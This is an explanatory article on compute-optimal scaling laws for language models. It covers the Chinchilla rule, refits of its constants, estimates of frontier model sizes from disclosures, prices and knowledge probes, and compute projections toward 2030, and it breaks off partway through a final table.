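# What compute-optimal training implies about the size of future frontier AI models

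## The rule for splitting training compute between model size and data

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed compute budget between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from so that the model predicts text as well as the budget allows. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out rules for this division between 2020 and 2022. Forecasters can use these rules to turn an estimate of future training budgets into an estimate of the size of future frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

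A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values, and "model size" means how many there are. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word by OpenAI's estimate.

The compute-optimal rule is about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text from the ones before it. The rule does not cover the later reinforcement learning stage, in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters according to how the attempts score.

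It relates two quantities, training compute and loss. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), which measure an amount of computation and not a speed. Loss measures the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held out from training, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

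### What a pretraining run costs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an estimate of cost that researchers still use:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how a small change to each parameter would change the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N.

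The formula leaves out one part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The computation for that part grows with the length of the passage, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* leaves it out only for training on shorter passages. For those passages the estimate is good. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts were 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

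A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a sparse model uses only some of its total parameters, called its active parameters. For a sparse model, N in the formula for training compute is the number of active parameters.

With C fixed, the formula fixes the product of N and D. A developer who doubles the model must halve the text.

### The loss law

Researchers disagreed about the best split. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that extra compute (C) should go mostly into model size, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and training tokens (D) as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about five times larger on less than twice as much text. Developers did roughly this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530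 billion parameters and was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, reopened the question by training more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that the final loss followed a formula with three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can eliminate, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for too little training, and it shrinks as the number of tokens grows. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) interprets the three terms in the same way. A, B, α and β are constants with no deep meaning of their own. Researchers find them by fitting the curve to many small training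 runs, then use the curve to predict the error of a large run before paying for it.

The best split follows from the two penalties. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger at fixed compute. The cost formula then takes away about 1% of the tokens. The size penalty falls by about α percent of itself and the data penalty rises by about β percent of itself. Enlarging the model pays until these two effects cancel, which happens when

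α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) is a constant. The two exponents add up to one, as they must when N · D equals C/6. If α and β are equal, each exponent is exactly one half, and both N and D grow as the square root of compute. In the fits α and β are close to equal. That near-coincidence is the whole reason for raising size and text together. Had the size penalty faded much faster than the data penalty, extra compute would go mainly into text.

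Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from full training curves gave 0.50 for model size and 0.50 for text. Training models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and finding the size with the lowest loss gave 0.49 and 0.51. Fitting the formula above gave 0.46 and 0.54.

If both quantities grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant. Write r for that ratio, the number of training tokens per parameter, so that D = r · N. The cost formula becomes C = 6 · r · N², and therefore

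N = √(C/(6r)) and D = r · N

These two lines convert a compute budget into a model size. Four times the compute gives a model twice as large trained on twice as much text, and a hundred times the compute gives ten times of each. Under the 2020 advice, the same hundredfold increase would have given a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times the text. Model size also falls with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so a developer who quadruples that ratio gets a model half the size for the same compute.

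### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their fits that the best model for Gopher's training compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Gopher's 280 billion. They tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. With C = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP and r = 20, the formula for N gives the same model size, since the square root of 4.9 × 10²¹ is 70 billion.

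The table compares the two models. Its size and data penalties come from putting each model's N and D into the loss law. The calculation uses the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated at the research institute Epoch AI in *Chinchilla scaling*: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
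| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute from 6 · N · D | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Average score on 62 BIG-bench tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Gopher's size penalty was small and its data penalty large. Multiplying each penalty by its exponent shows that making Gopher 1% smaller and training it on 1% more tokens would have lowered the data penalty by nearly three times as much as it raised the size penalty. Chinchilla was almost exactly at the balance point, and the re-estimated constants put the ideal size for its budget at about 73 billion parameters. The gap in compute between the two models in the table comes mostly from the rough formula. Hoffmann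 and colleagues' more detailed count gives Gopher 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and they treat the two budgets as equal.

Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, doing better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, although its predicted loss was only 0.026 lower. Most of that loss is the floor E, which no training can remove, so it is fairer to compare the loss above the floor, which is 0.157 for Chinchilla, about 14% less than Gopher's 0.182. Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it costs less to run.

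Some of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher came from other changes to training. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer version of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a side test with models of 680 million parameters, the Chinchilla set-up beat the Gopher one. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the split better. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, about the size the 2020 advice implied, and one of 2.80 billion, about the size their own fit implied, with the same ratio of depth to width. The smaller model reached the lower loss.

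Several differences in method may explain why the earlier work reached such a different result. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each update to the parameters) for all their runs. Stopping such a run early gives a worse loss than using a schedule planned for the shorter length, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many below 100 million parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that attributes much of the gap to whether the parameter count N includes the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers. That table makes up a large share of a small model's parameters.

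### How firm the rule is

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the DeepMind data from the published plots and found that the original fit of the loss law described it poorly. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because intervals that tight would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs and DeepMind had about 400. The error mattered more for larger models. At 400 million parameters, the original fit and the training-curve method gave compute budgets within about 15% of each other. At a trillion parameters, the original fit gave a budget more than four times as large, 5.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 1.27 × 10²⁶. The corrected constants remove most of this disagreement and are consistent with a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

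Schaeffer and colleagues then noticed that the parameter counts behind the DeepMind analysis were ambiguous, with three possible readings that differed by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under each reading, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately distorted the counts, the effect was larger if the distortion differed between small and large models, because this makes the ratio change as compute grows, but only sizeable distortions changed the conclusion.

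Other methods also support the near-equal split. In a refit in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), model size grows as C^0.51 and text as C^0.49. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that flexible statistical methods, including a small neural network, fit the same data better than the three-part law does, but the best splits extracted from that network agree fairly well with those from the law. Developers of new designs still use the same tools, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits the same law, with C = 6ND, to three architectures.

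The square-root growth is therefore better established than any particular ratio, which varies with the data and the training method. Even the growth rate depends somewhat on the chosen formula. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) extends the law to include the number of tokens processed between updates, and its implied best model sizes match those from a direct fit only over a narrow range of compute. It concludes that the extended law is a poor tool for choosing N and D. That seems right, and any single curve is unreliable far outside the data it was fitted to.

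Frontier training budgets are far outside the range DeepMind tested. The largest of the nine budgets in its experiment was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Chinchilla itself used about 200 times that. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more than 30,000 times the largest budget tested. At the high end of the tested range, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size fell slightly below their straight-line trend, and they warned that they might still be overestimating how large the best models should be.

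### What the rule leaves out

The loss law assumes that text is unlimited and, as Lovelace and colleagues stress, that every token is unique. All the DeepMind runs used less than one full pass through the available text. Under the rule, the amount of text needed grows as the square root of compute, so a large enough compute budget must exhaust the supply. Repeating text helps at first but eventually does harm. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, the best use of further compute at that point was a larger model with fewer repetitions.

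The cost formula measures operations, not memory. A sparse model can store many times more parameters than it uses on each token without adding much to C, but those parameters still have to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run the model.

The compute needed to serve a model, by contrast, favours smaller models. Each token processed for a user takes a forward pass of about 2N operations, and a popular model may process far more tokens in service than it did in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats 20 tokens per parameter as the best choice only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget, and notes that developers often go well past it for models they expect to serve widely. In this practice, called over-training, developers spend extra compute training a smaller model on more text so that it reaches the same quality as a larger one and is cheaper to run.

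Developers also spend part of their training compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining, so C in the rule is smaller than the headline total. Improvements in capability increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the same international report. The loss law predicts only how well a model guesses the next token, and has no term for what a model gains from practice at tasks.

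## How large frontier models have been since 2020

The square-root rule gives a model size for every training budget. Those sizes are hard to compare with real models because the companies with the strongest models no longer publish parameter counts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company did not publish, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

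Since then, firm figures have come mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. For closed models, outsiders estimate the size from prices, output speeds and knowledge tests, or they repeat rumours. The table lists both total parameters, the number reported in headlines, and active parameters, which the cost formula uses.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | How the figure is known |
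|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | Rumoured |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | about 200 billion | unknown | Inferred from price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2024 | about 400 billion | unknown | Inferred from price and speed, more loosely |
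| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4 series (Anthropic) | 2025–2026 | about 3.6 trillion | about 450 billion | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Qwen 3.8 (Alibaba) | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Disclosed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
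| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 8 to 10 trillion | about 1.3 trillion | Outside estimates |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 2026 | 10 trillion | unknown | Outside estimate, from a rumour before release |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | planned for 2026 | 6 trillion | unknown | Elon Musk's statement |

### The disclosed sizes

None of the open-weight models in the table from 2025 or 2026 uses as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did in 2020. Their total parameter counts have grown because developers moved to mixture-of-experts designs, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. DeepSeek R1 stored 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion per token, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) reports a trillion parameters for the company's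 models, of which 32 billion are active per token, according to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). The latter paper also lists two smaller open-weight models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 117 billion.

The 2026 releases are larger. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) adds that K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts and calls it the largest open-weight release up to the summer of 2026. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*) and published the weights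 at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

DeepSeek published enough about V4-Pro to work out its compute. With 49 billion active parameters (N) and 33 trillion training tokens (D), 6 · N · D comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 30 times GPT-3's pretraining compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a dense model of about 280 billion parameters. DeepSeek instead used roughly 670 tokens per active parameter. V4-Pro has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a third as many active parameters.

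Total parameter count alone can be very misleading. In 2021 Alibaba trained M6, a model with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 chips for ten days, using about 1% of the energy that GPT-3 took, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* ("The 10-trillion-parameter model is destined to be caged", August 2026). M6 reached that count through extreme sparsity, and the article rates it below today's small open-weight models.

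The article also puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, but the correct figure is 2.4 trillion, as other reports state. Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed the model, lists 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones on its page, and the model's file name includes both numbers. The team says that Qwen3.8-Max, the version it sells, is based on this open-weight model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the commercial version as activating roughly 4% of its parameters, which matches 95 billion out of 2.4 trillion.

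A developer's newest model is not always its largest. DeepSeek followed V4-Pro with the smaller V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and activates 8 or 16 billion of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well in the company's own tests before the later stages of training.

### Inferring size from price and speed

To produce a token, chips have to read a model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them. A larger model takes more chip time per token, so it costs more to serve and usually delivers text more slowly to each user. The company serving it can lower the cost by handling more requests at once, but each user then gets text more slowly. To estimate a model's size, an outsider can calculate the company's lowest possible cost per token at each speed, for a given chip and a range of model sizes. The outsider then looks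 for the size whose cost curve best fits the advertised price and measured speed, after allowing for profit.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied this method in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024). Erdil first noted that the best open-weight models of the time, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, scored better overall than the original GPT-4. A model could therefore match GPT-4 at a small fraction of its rumoured size.

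OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Because GPT-4o was both faster and much cheaper, it was probably much smaller.

Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size using an internal Epoch AI model of serving on Nvidia's H200 chip, valuing an hour of chip time at $3. At $10 per million output tokens, a chip must generate 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 a second across all its users, to cover that cost, ignoring what customers pay for input. The Epoch model gave the best combinations of speed and cost for GPT-4 and for scaled-down copies of it. To run comfortably above 100 tokens per second per user and leave room for a markup, GPT-4o had to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4. An eighth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion,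 which Erdil rounded to about 200 billion. Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which makes the range 100 to 400 billion.

There is less evidence for the estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. At that speed and price, a very well optimised system might just have covered the cost of serving the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, so the model had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. It also stayed fast on inputs of 100,000 tokens. Erdil guessed from this evidence that it had about 400 billion parameters.

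Both estimates depend on the rumour that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, because Erdil measured the newer models against GPT-4. They also assume that the newer models had roughly the same ratio of active to total parameters as GPT-4. Price and speed depend mainly on active parameters, so a sparser GPT-4o could have had many more total parameters than estimated. The decrease in size is much more certain than the specific estimates, because no plausible markup explains both a sixfold fall in price and a large gain in speed.

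Open-weight models from 2026, whose sizes are public, show how misleading price can be as a guide to size. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* records that Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Alibaba charges $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max. The two models have almost the same number of active parameters, but K3's output price is two and a half times as high. Anthropic charged the same output price as K3's for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Erdil's estimate of that model's size is a seventh of K3's total size.

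### Inferring size from what a model remembers

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the company Pine AI estimated the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge instead of their prices. A model can't work out a fact such as the founding year of an obscure journal by reasoning, so it has to store it. Other researchers estimate that models store about two to four bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Li fitted a line to these results and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

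When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, which is wider than the uncertainty of twofold or more that Li gives for inferring size from price. The method also underestimates the size of models trained to refuse questions, because a refusal looks the same as not knowing the answer. Its advantage is that it responds to total parameters, which predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models much better than active parameters did, whereas price mostly reflects active parameters. Li considers it plausible that several closed models are larger than the largest open-weight model in the sample.

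### Mythos, GPT-6 and Grok

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published sizes for their 2026 flagships. The most explicit outside estimate for Claude Mythos 5 comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling on the forum LessWrong. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5", has 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters. Nesov worked out what size of model 2026 hardware could train and serve, then matched the result to a product. The active count comes from the square-root rule, assuming 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute and about 120 tokens per parameter. The total assumes a sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, of about eight. TMTPost estimates that Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters and that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, has 3 to 5 trillion.

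Anthropic's pricing does not confirm Nesov's figure. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, and the cost of processing input grows roughly in proportion to active parameters. If Anthropic charged as much per active parameter as Moonshot does for Kimi K3, Mythos 5 would have about 350 billion active parameters, a quarter of Nesov's estimate. Better chips, fuller use of them or a lower profit margin could explain some of the difference, but outsiders cannot observe any of these.

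The 10 trillion figure for GPT-6 is weaker still. TMTPost reported it as a rumour before the model came out, in an article that also gives the wrong size for Qwen 3.8 and, in one passage, credits Mythos 5 to OpenAI. The same article states that an OpenAI model code-named Astra had fewer than 10 trillion parameters, and OpenAI later released GPT-6 under the name Astra. Such rumours also change quickly. *从1.6万亿到5万亿* ("From 1.6 trillion to 5 trillion"), a self-published investor post of October 2026, describes how the rumoured size of the next model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, jumped from 1.6 trillion to between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion.

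Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given a figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5, a planned model. *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* assumes this figure when working out which companies had the hardware to serve such a model. Musk's statement is better evidence than an anonymous rumour, but plans change, and nobody outside xAI can check the number.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some had taken considerably less. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also clarified that the figure includes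 reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from the following day.

In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that Anthropic did not consider Claude Sonnet 3.7 a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training it.

Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" allows exceptions, so the statement is consistent with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its generally available counterpart, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5, and that the models below that threshold are more likely Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. The largest Claude models might therefore still fit the International AI Safety Report's earlier judgement that the biggest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

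Nesov nevertheless lowered an estimate of the Opus 4 series' size. The earlier guess assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives about 650 billion active parameters from N = √(C/(6r)). The new guess assumes a quarter of the compute and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 450 billion. With the sparsity of eight that Nesov assumes, the total is about 3.6 trillion parameters. To reconcile the smaller model with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also lowered the assumed share of the chips' theoretical speed achieved in serving, from 0.6–0.7 to about 0.4. These estimates are uncertain, since two quite different sizes fit the same price under different efficiency assumptions.

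The estimate for Mythos 5 is probably too high as well. In the December reply, Nesov considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, well below the 1.3 × 10²⁷ used for the 10 trillion parameter estimate, although the two figures count operations at different precisions. At 60 tokens per parameter, the lower figure gives about 0.9 trillion active parameters and, at a sparsity of eight, roughly 7 trillion in total. If the other Claude models are compute-optimal, 10²⁶ FLOP at the same ratio gives at most about 530 billion active parameters. Over-trained models would be smaller.

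Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss over time on the same day as McCandlish's statement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a similar curve that OpenAI had released in November. The curves do not give parameter counts, but Nesov thinks they suggest that both companies continue pretraining existing models and release the results as new ones. If so, several product names can share one parameter count, and a new version number is not evidence of a larger model.

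McCandlish's figures are weak evidence about other companies. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though McCandlish acknowledged that the company cannot see their data.

### Two forecasts and a growth rate

The first of two forecasts at the end of Erdil's December 2024 article gave about 80% odds that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. It probably failed. Every disclosed size from 2025 in the table is below GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI did release GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, but Nesov believes that o3 and GPT-5.1 were built on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, in which case OpenAI's main line stayed far smaller than GPT-4 throughout 2025. The strongest evidence for the forecast is Nesov's estimate that the Opus 4 series is about twice GPT-4's size. Of the disclosed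 models in the table, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 were the first to pass 1.8 trillion, more than a year later than Erdil forecast.

The second forecast gave about 60% odds that frontier model sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation appeared. That period runs to about the middle of 2028, so the outcome is still open, but growth has been fast so far. Moonshot went from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in a year. Three years at that pace would mean a 22-fold increase, though two releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend. Erdil expected the next generation to return roughly to the size of GPT-4, and a model of 7 to 10 trillion parameters would already be four to six times that size.

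By contrast, the market research firm Omdia reported in spring 2026 that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* summarises the finding but does not list the models or separate total from active parameters. The figure also does not measure how much compute was used to train the models.

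Growth of 5% a year for five years totals 28%, but Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3. The starting point could explain much of the difference. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters in 2021, and growth of 5% a year from there gives about 680 billion in 2026, less than half the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Starting from M6's 10 trillion gives almost 13 trillion, more than the highest estimate for Mythos 5. Omdia's slow growth rate is therefore plausible for total parameters only if the 2021 baseline includes very sparse experimental models like M6. Omdia also published its analysis before the release of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, the two largest disclosed models in the table.

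## Parameter and token counts the rule gives for 2027–2030

If compute were the only limit, a forecaster could calculate the size of a future frontier model from the estimated compute, C, of the largest training run in a given year. The number of parameters would be N = √(C/(6r)), where r is the number of training tokens per parameter. This calculation ignores the limits set by available text, chip memory and serving costs, so it is only a baseline for measuring how much each of them changes the result.

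### How forecasters project training compute

A run's compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and got about 40% of their theoretical speed. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the run lasted 72 days, so it used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

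In 2024 Epoch AI used this kind of arithmetic to ask whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each input, it estimated how much one developer could obtain and the largest training run that amount would allow. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
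|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text and other data | enough for the runs at right | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. The Llama run needed about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI projected about 90 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. A company that had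 a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one run would have about 8 gigawatts for that run.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company could buy a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Factories for advanced packaging and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each chip, limit how quickly supply can grow, and Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

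Later figures are broadly in line with the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, projects about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the earlier figure, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Power looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, though it must also use that capacity to serve its users.

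The world's stock of chips is a bigger worry, because it grows more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity in 2025. If runs grew a thousandfold in five years while capacity grew a hundredfold, a single run would take up about a quarter of the world's capacity. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's capacity for all purposes. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is therefore possible, but it would take a far larger share of the world's chips than a frontier run did in 2025.

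Money is harder to project than either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending is on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026, so they will need more outside finance. Even so, Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

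### Why runs should not last much longer than nine months

Developers can also get more compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer training had supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Run length can't keep growing indefinitely, because a developer who starts a long run is stuck with the chips and algorithms of the starting date while both keep improving.

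Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve about threefold and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, for a combined factor of 4.05. If a training run must finish by a fixed date, a run of T years gets T years of computing but uses technology that is T years old by the end, so its useful output is proportional to T / 4.05^T. This is greatest at T = 1/ln 4.05, which is about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

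If the trend continues, training runs would reach the ceiling on their length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. They may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. If they stay at that length, the threefold power saving from longer runs disappears. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6, and the 8 gigawatts in Epoch AI's central case would support only about 10²⁹ FLOP.

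### The rule applied to four budgets

The table gives the optimal parameter and token counts for each compute budget at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and at a ratio of 40. The years assume that training compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Year on trend | Parameters, ratio 20 | Tokens, ratio 20 | Parameters, ratio 40 | Tokens, ratio 40 |
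|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2024–2025 | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.65 trillion | 26 trillion |
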